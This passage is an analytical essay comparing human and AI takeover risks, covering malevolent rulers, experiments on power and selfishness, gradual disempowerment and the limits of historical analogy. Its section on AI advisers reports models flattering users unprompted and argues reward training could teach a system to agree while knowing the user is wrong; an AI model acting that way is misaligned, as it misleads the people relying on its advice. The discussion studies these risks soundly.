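In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that people willing to seize power for themselves are more likely than others to be manipulative, narcissistic or callous. They might also want revenge or enjoy other people's pain. For these reasons he leans towards thinking that a human who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that took over by itself, though he is unsure.

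Davidson also gives a reason for hope similar to the optimist's. Selfish people often behave badly because it gets them something, so a world leader who already has everything might treat people better once his power was secure. This doesn't apply to someone who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

A simple calculation shows why selection matters. Let *p* be the share of people who would rule monstrously, and suppose each of them is *r* times as likely as anybody else to end up in charge. Then

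chance of a monstrous ruler = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + 1 − *p*)

The optimist thinks that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards others in general. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent when *r* is 5 and about 34 percent when *r* is 50. The chance stays at or below 10 percent, the top of his range for very bad outcomes, only if *r* is no more than 11. The calculation assumes that only sadistic people would cause very bad outcomes, so it leaves out fanatics and people who make terrible mistakes.

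Nobody has measured *r*, and it probably depends on how the ruler gets power. A person who plans a violent coup has to be willing to kill, but someone who inherits control of a company, or wins election to a post that AI later makes all-powerful, does not. The optimist also rightly notes that people often gain power because others trust them, though a good liar can win trust too.

Althaus and Baumann (2020) take the danger of cruel leaders more seriously in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They focus on four traits that often occur together: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They cite reports that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and that Mao took pleasure in watching people suffer. They warn that someone like that with advanced AI could cause suffering on a scale that has never been possible.

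The evidence about personality is weak. Researchers can't give dead dictators personality tests, and one of the sources on Mao is a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians of China consider unreliable. Althaus and Baumann also note that historians may look harder for malevolent traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good. Extreme ideology or political chaos may have mattered more than character. Still, some autocrats, such as Atatürk in Turkey and Gorbachev in the Soviet Union, seem to have had milder personalities and used their power much less destructively.

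Cruel people would be hard to keep out of power even if everyone agreed to try. Psychologists usually measure cruelty and related traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Much of the research on psychopaths uses prisoners, who may differ from psychopaths who haven't been caught. The most dangerous people may control their impulses well and seem charming.

### Does power make people worse?

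Even a fairly decent person might behave worse after gaining power. This is hard to test by watching real leaders, because selfish people may be more likely to become leaders. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by choosing leaders at random.

In the first experiment, 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland became leaders and decided how to divide real money. Leaders could keep a default division, give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, in which case their followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 extra points and their followers lost 180.

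| Leader's position | Estimated chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent chose the selfish option. Some of the students then became leaders and made fifteen decisions each. Along the way, a randomly chosen group received more followers and a more profitable selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47 percent of those whose power stayed low avoided it during the later rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but this did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

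The effect was stronger in people with high testosterone. Mead (2018) suggests this may be because power makes such people feel entitled to special treatment. But a student with slightly raised testosterone is very different from a dictator, and we can't use either study to judge which politicians to trust.

The experiments also did not isolate the effect of power. A leader with three followers took only 20 points from each instead of 60 from a single person, so he may have felt that he was doing less harm. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money, so some leaders may have responded to the larger gain rather than to a feeling of power. The leaders were anonymous, the sums were small, and nobody could punish them. Most importantly, they gained money from their selfish choices. A ruler who already commanded 10,000 units would have little use for another 50 points, so the results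 are better evidence about greed than about how people behave when they already have everything they want.

The optimist believes that completely secure power would gradually make the people who hold it better. He argues that frightened and competitive people behave badly, while people who are happy and safe rarely abuse those who depend on them. A ruler would also have centuries to think, hear criticism and change his mind. The optimist expects that most people would eventually conclude that others should be free and happy.

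No one has ever held such power, so there is no direct evidence of how a ruler with advanced AI would treat people. People in rich countries today are safer and more comfortable than almost anyone in the past. They treat their pets kindly but still buy meat from factory farms, where animals often live in terrible conditions. An optimist would say that they do this because the meat is cheap, whereas such a ruler would gain nothing by causing harm. But shoppers could avoid most of this suffering at a modest cost, and few do, so people don't always help the powerless, even when they would give up little by doing so.

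Comfort can also make people less likely to question themselves. A critic of the optimist's view imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty he hasn't chosen. Such a child might not grow up to be wise or kind. A ruler could spend centuries on entertainment, or ask AI to change his personality before he had thought carefully about what he should become.

### Would AI advisers tell a ruler the truth?

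Good advice would at least prevent mistakes like the one in Ryazan. The optimist thinks a superintelligent system would be bad at its job if it couldn't separate truth from wishful thinking, so a ruler would get flattery only if he asked for it. The optimist also thinks someone who seizes power would be unlikely to ask, because choosing to be deceived is an act of weakness. But he concedes that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, which could lead a ruler to order his AI to flatter him.

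Current AI systems flatter people who never asked for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model praised and agreed with users too readily. The company said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Later that year, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better.

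More capable systems may be able to answer accurately more often, but they won't necessarily do so. If developers reward a system for pleasing its user, it could learn how the user is wrong and still give answers that agree with him. A ruler who kept choosing the version he liked best could end up with a system that flatters him, even if he never asked for flattery.

An honest AI system would still influence a ruler by what it mentioned and what it left out. It might point out contradictions in his moral views, or truthfully tell him that he would be happier if he took up a particular religion. Over many years, these choices could matter as much as the system's accuracy, so the people who trained it might have a large effect on how he ruled.

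The pessimist doubts that rulers would accept an adviser who ever refused them. He cites a dispute from early 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court.

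This dispute was about what the military could use AI for, not whether AI should give honest advice. A government might reject limits on how it uses a tool and still want accurate reports from it. The department also had a serious argument that elected officials and the law, not a private company, should decide what an army may do. Letting Anthropic overrule the government on military matters would also concentrate power. But the case shows that even in a democracy with independent courts, a government may push hard to remove restrictions that its AI supplier thinks are necessary.

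Good advice also can't help people if the ruler wants to hurt them. Accurate information about who was hiding and where would have helped the Nazis kill more people. An AI adviser would protect people from a cruel ruler only if it sometimes refused to obey, and then he might replace it with one that always obeyed.

### Could people lose out even without a dictator?

All of this assumes that somebody takes control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people could lose their influence even if nobody seized power and no AI system rebelled. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. Films, for example, need human writers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, organisations have less reason to care what people want.

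This could happen without any organisation intending it. A company that kept its human staff while its rivals switched to cheaper AI might go out of business, and a government that refused to use AI might fall behind foreign states. The changes could also reinforce each other, because AI companies with growing profits could lobby for laws that suited them, while AI-generated media made those laws seem reasonable. By the time most people objected, strikes and boycotts might no longer put pressure on companies or governments.

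In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil, which can pay for a government that neglects its people. They argue that companies and states that earn their money from AI have less reason to invest in schools, health and decent wages.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners, and the government taxes everything at 30 percent. Workers provide 18 of its 30 in revenue. After AI takes over most jobs, the economy produces 1,000, but workers receive only 20 of it. They now provide 6 out of 300, or 2 percent. The government could lose every one of its workers and hardly notice the difference in its budget. (The numbers are invented.)

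A government with ten times as much revenue could also afford to be far more generous than before. Whether it would be depends largely on whether people can still vote it out. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, saves much of its oil revenue for its citizens. This is encouraging for countries that enter the AI age as democracies. But Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and defend the country, so its experience can't show what would happen in a democracy that didn't need its people for any of these.

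Some people doubt that humans could lose influence so quietly. AI systems that really served their users could warn them about what was happening and help them organise against it. Companies would also still have human owners, and someone would be profiting. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a slower route to a world in which a few people have nearly everything. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes how shares in AI companies might rise enormously in value, leaving their owners and descendants rich forever, while people who started without capital stayed poor.

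Voters could prevent much of this by taxing AI profits and giving everyone a share. This would be easiest while governments and companies still needed their work, but many may see no reason to act that early if their wages are still rising and the question of who will own the machines seems twenty years away.

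## How much can past cases prove about an unprecedented one?

The optimist and the pessimist who debated how a ruler with advanced AI would behave could learn from the same dictators and empires, yet they expected very different things. Past cases support a forecast only after someone decides which ones to count and how much they resemble the new one.

### Does the answer depend on which cases we count?

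If a small group used AI to seize a government, we could compare the new regime with autocracies in general or only with totalitarian states. Totalitarian states look far deadlier than most autocracies, partly because a one-party state that controlled people without terror would not count as totalitarian. If we forecast from totalitarian states alone, we would be assuming some of the harm we want to predict.

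Even with an agreed list of cases, the ranking depends on whether we count deaths or the share of humanity killed. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Most are wars, but they also include the violence of Stalin's and Mao's governments against their own citizens. The Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million, which was about 3 percent of humanity. China's Three Kingdoms wars in the third century killed an estimated 38 million, but that was nearly 19 percent of a world population of about 200 million.

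The Three Kingdoms wars lasted sixty years or more, and historians sometimes give one name to many separate wars. Researchers could cut every long conflict into pieces of at most 25 years, but Cirillo and Taleb point out that there is no reason to choose 25 years over 17. For a forecast about a world ruler, the share of people killed is probably more useful than the number, because such a ruler would have far more subjects than Stalin or Mao did.

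### Which cases go missing?

Suppose there have been 100 comparable regimes, and 10 of them killed at least 1 percent of their subjects. Historians have written about all 10, but about only 15 of the 90 milder ones. Someone who read every book would find that 10 regimes out of 25, or 40 percent, were murderous, when the true figure is 10 percent. (These counts are invented.)

Choosing only the deadliest cases also makes it hard to tell what set them apart. Researchers who blame fanaticism for eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800 would need to know how common fanaticism was among regimes that killed few people. If 80 percent of those regimes were fanatical too, fanaticism would not distinguish the two groups.

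Some terrible cases are also missing from the record. Nobody recorded the wars that Native Americans fought before Europeans arrived, and a massacre that kills nearly everyone leaves few witnesses. Researchers also tend to study places where they can make a good comparison. Economists learned a lot about United Fruit partly because Costa Rica's government happened to redraw the border of the company's land in 1904, but that plantation may not be typical of others.

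### Why are average death tolls so unstable?

Adult heights vary so little that one very tall man barely changes the average of a hundred people. Death tolls vary enormously. If 99 regimes each killed 10,000 people and one killed 40 million, the average would be about 410,000. Someone who had studied only the first 99 would put it at 10,000. (The death tolls are invented.)

Cirillo and Taleb found that deaths in war follow this pattern. For large conflicts, their result is roughly

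chance of more than *x* deaths ∝ *x*^(−1/*ξ*)

where *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) measures how common extreme cases are. They estimate it at about 1.5. Conflicts at least ten times as deadly are then about a fifth as common. Because each kills ten times as many people, every tenfold step up the scale adds about twice as many expected deaths as the step before. If the steps went on forever, the average would be infinite.

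No war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb used this limit to estimate the true average death toll of large conflicts, meaning the average that a much longer record would show. They stretched the scale of deaths so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted a curve to the stretched data and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in the 2015 population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, but they estimate the true average at 36.9 million. With other cut-offs between 50,000 and 1 million, their estimate was 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average.

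*ξ* stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of trials in which up to a tenth of the large conflicts were randomly removed. Above that level, the average would be infinite if war deaths had no upper limit. The estimate of the true average is less certain, because it assumes that the curve still holds for wars deadlier than any on record.

Long quiet periods are also weak evidence that the danger has passed. Wars that killed at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average. If they happen at random, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52 percent (e^(−60/93)). Similarly, we can't conclude much from the fact that no regime since the Khmer Rouge has killed a fifth of its people.

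### Are these really separate cases?

The famines under Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge did not come about independently. Mao's government copied Soviet collective farms, and the Khmer Rouge called their programme a "Super Great Leap Forward".

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information related cases contain:

equivalent number of independent cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

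where *n* is the number of cases and *c* is the correlation between any two of them. If four regimes have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.6 independent cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 100 regimes worth only about 9. Nobody knows the right value of *c* for dictatorships, but it is surely above zero.

Companies and empires also learned from one another, though wars far apart in place and time are easier to treat as independent. Cirillo and Taleb, for example, ask how a rebellion in eighth-century China could have depended on an Arab siege of Constantinople a few decades earlier.

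### What if the new case is outside the record?

No past ruler has been certain to keep power, and all of them needed other people's work. Suppose researchers scored every ruler's security from 0 to 10, found nobody above 7, and saw that the more secure rulers treated people better. Treatment might keep improving up to 10, or it might get much worse after 8, when the ruler no longer needs anybody. Both possibilities fit the data, and studying more rulers who score 7 or lower wouldn't help us choose between them.

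Brands and Suri (2016) write in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* that the differences between two periods almost always matter more than the similarities. They still want historians to advise governments, because officials will draw on the past whether or not anyone helps them do it well.

### How much should history count?

The invented count of 100 regimes, 10 of which killed at least 1 percent of their subjects, can show how much a forecast depends on things other than history. Suppose we start with no idea how common such regimes are and treat every rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After seeing *k* murderous regimes out of *n*, the chance that the next one will be murderous is

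(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = 11 / 102 ≈ 10.8%

This applies to a new regime of the same kind. A reader who doubts that a ruler with advanced AI would be of the same kind might give history only half the weight:

forecast = 0.5 × 10.8% + 0.5 × what the reader would otherwise expect

The second part might come from views about human nature or about what AI will be able to do. The table shows the forecasts of two readers who disagree about it.

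| Weight on history | Reader who otherwise expects 1% | Reader who otherwise expects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.8% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 46.1% |

If both readers give past cases half the weight in their forecasts, one forecast is still about five times the other, although both readers accept the same history. Better records would hardly narrow the gap. If historians found 10,000 comparable regimes and 1,000 of them were murderous, the two forecasts would be 5.5 and 30.0 percent. Doubling the number of murderous regimes from 10 to 20 would raise each forecast by only about 5 points and leave the readers 24.5 points apart.

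The part that doesn't come from history therefore determines the result, unless history gets nearly all the weight. We can't get the right weight from the count either. Caplan's 5 percent for a lasting world dictatorship and the optimist's 1 to 10 percent for a very bad outcome both depend heavily on judgements of this kind.

The calculation also treats a regime that killed 1 percent of its people the same as one that killed 25 percent. When a few cases account for most of the deaths, we need to forecast how many people could die as well as how often something terrible happens.

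### How did analogies mislead American leaders on Vietnam?

Leaders who look to history usually rely on one or two cases that they remember well. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used interviews and declassified documents to study why the United States sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965. He argues that comparisons with the Munich agreement of 1938, the Korean War and France's 1954 defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam shaped the decision and were not just excuses for it.

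At Munich, Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. While considering Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself, "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that the comparison was wrong. The United States lost the war, in which more than 50,000 of its soldiers and millions of Vietnamese died.

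Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, explains that leaders use a comparison with a past case to judge how much is at stake, whether force is right and whether it will work, but the comparison draws their attention away from the differences between the cases. The Munich comparison also depends on the assumption that Hitler would have backed down, or lost a smaller war, if Britain had stood firm in 1938, which nobody can know.

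One precedent can also support opposite policies. Johnson concluded from the Korean War that he should be firm, while George Ball, a senior State Department official, concluded that the United States should avoid long, limited wars. In 2009, according to Brands and Suri, White House officials who doubted the case for expanding the war in Afghanistan were reading a book about the folly of escalation in Vietnam. Military leaders preferred another book, which argued that the army had learned to fight effectively in Vietnam before public support collapsed.

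Khong's documents show which comparisons officials used, but not what Johnson would have done without those comparisons. Johnson also had political reasons to fear losing South Vietnam, so the comparisons weren't the only cause of the war.

### How can someone check an analogy?

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, proposed in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that before deciding anything, officials should write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. The officials should then list the similarities and differences between the present and any past case that comes to mind.

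Writing down presumptions can expose a simple mistake. In 1979 American officials discovered Soviet troops in Cuba and presumed they had just arrived. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962. By the time anyone realized this, the dispute had taken up months of President Jimmy Carter's time and weakened support for a nuclear arms treaty.

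According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), May thought people comparing two cases needed to find at least three likenesses and three differences, or else discuss the comparison further. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy's advisers examined comparisons carefully. One adviser likened a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. But Neustadt and May chose this example themselves, so it is weak evidence that their method leads to better decisions.

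A list of differences can mislead too. In 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared America's position in Vietnam with France's in 1954 and found almost nothing in common. France, for example, had half a million troops in a major war that was unpopular at home. France in 1950 or 1951, before it was so deeply involved, would have been a closer match. By 1968 the United States also had about half a million troops in Vietnam and a public that was turning against the war.

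The table applies the method to one precedent from each of the three reference classes. The third row gives an assumption someone would have to make to draw a reassuring lesson about AI.

| | Great Leap famine | Congo rubber companies | American nuclear monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Mao kept his policy after Peng Dehuai criticised it | Companies used violence to make villagers collect rubber | The United States did not use its monopoly for conquest |
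| Unclear | How much Mao knew, and when | How many people died | Whether morality or a shortage of bombs mattered more |
| Presumed | A better-informed ruler would have saved people | Companies that didn't need workers would have left them alone | A country with a far bigger lead would also hold back |
| Main likeness to the AI case | People depended on the state for food | The only authority over the companies shared their profits | One country led in a decisive technology |
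| Main difference | Frightened officials reported the harvests | The companies needed local labour | An attack could not have disarmed the Soviet Union cheaply |

One similarity and one difference for each precedent is fewer than May's three, but enough to show where each reassuring lesson is weak.

### Should we transfer outcomes or causes?

The rubber companies in the Congo used violence to get workers. A company with robots would not need those workers, so we can't conclude from the Congo that a company with powerful AI would kill millions of people. But a head of state who owned the leading AI company would have as little reason to restrain it as Leopold had to restrain his.

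For each precedent, we can ask what caused or prevented the harm, and whether that cause would still operate. AI that measured crops directly could prevent the false harvest reports that worsened the Great Leap famine, but it would not remove a ruler's willingness to let people starve. A government with robot armies might not face the shortage of bombs and willing soldiers that limited the United States after 1945, so only its moral objections would restrain it.

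The effect of one cause can also depend on another. In an invented example, false reports lead to 6 million deaths under a ruler who wants to save people and 10 million under one who has other priorities. With honest reports, nobody dies under the first ruler, but 9 million still die under the second. Honest reports save 6 million lives in one case and 1 million in the other. We therefore can't work out what share of past deaths came from bad information and subtract it from a forecast, because that share depends on what the ruler wants.

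### Where did our list of causes come from?

The most serious objection is that we learned which causes matter from the same few dictatorships, companies and empires. If historians neglected mild regimes, they may also have missed what kept those regimes mild. And if one regime copied another, a cause that seems to operate in both may be much less well supported than we think.

Some causes have better support than this objection suggests, because researchers have tested them in largely unrelated settings. The freedom to leave an employer seems to have helped workers in both Costa Rica and the United Arab Emirates. Neither country copied the other, so together they are fairly good evidence that this freedom helps workers. But employers wanted both groups of workers, so these cases can't show whether it would help people whom nobody wants to hire.

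Nor can past cases reveal a cause that has never operated. Nobody studying the wars of the nineteenth century would have learned about nuclear fallout, and a ruler with advanced AI might be able to alter people's minds in ways no dictator could. Suppose a reader considers every known cause and arrives at a 5 percent chance of a terrible outcome. She also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that something not on the list will decide the matter, and that it is as likely to be terrible as not. Her forecast becomes

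0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

These percentages are invented too, but 10 of the 14 points come from causes that she could not have found in any history book.
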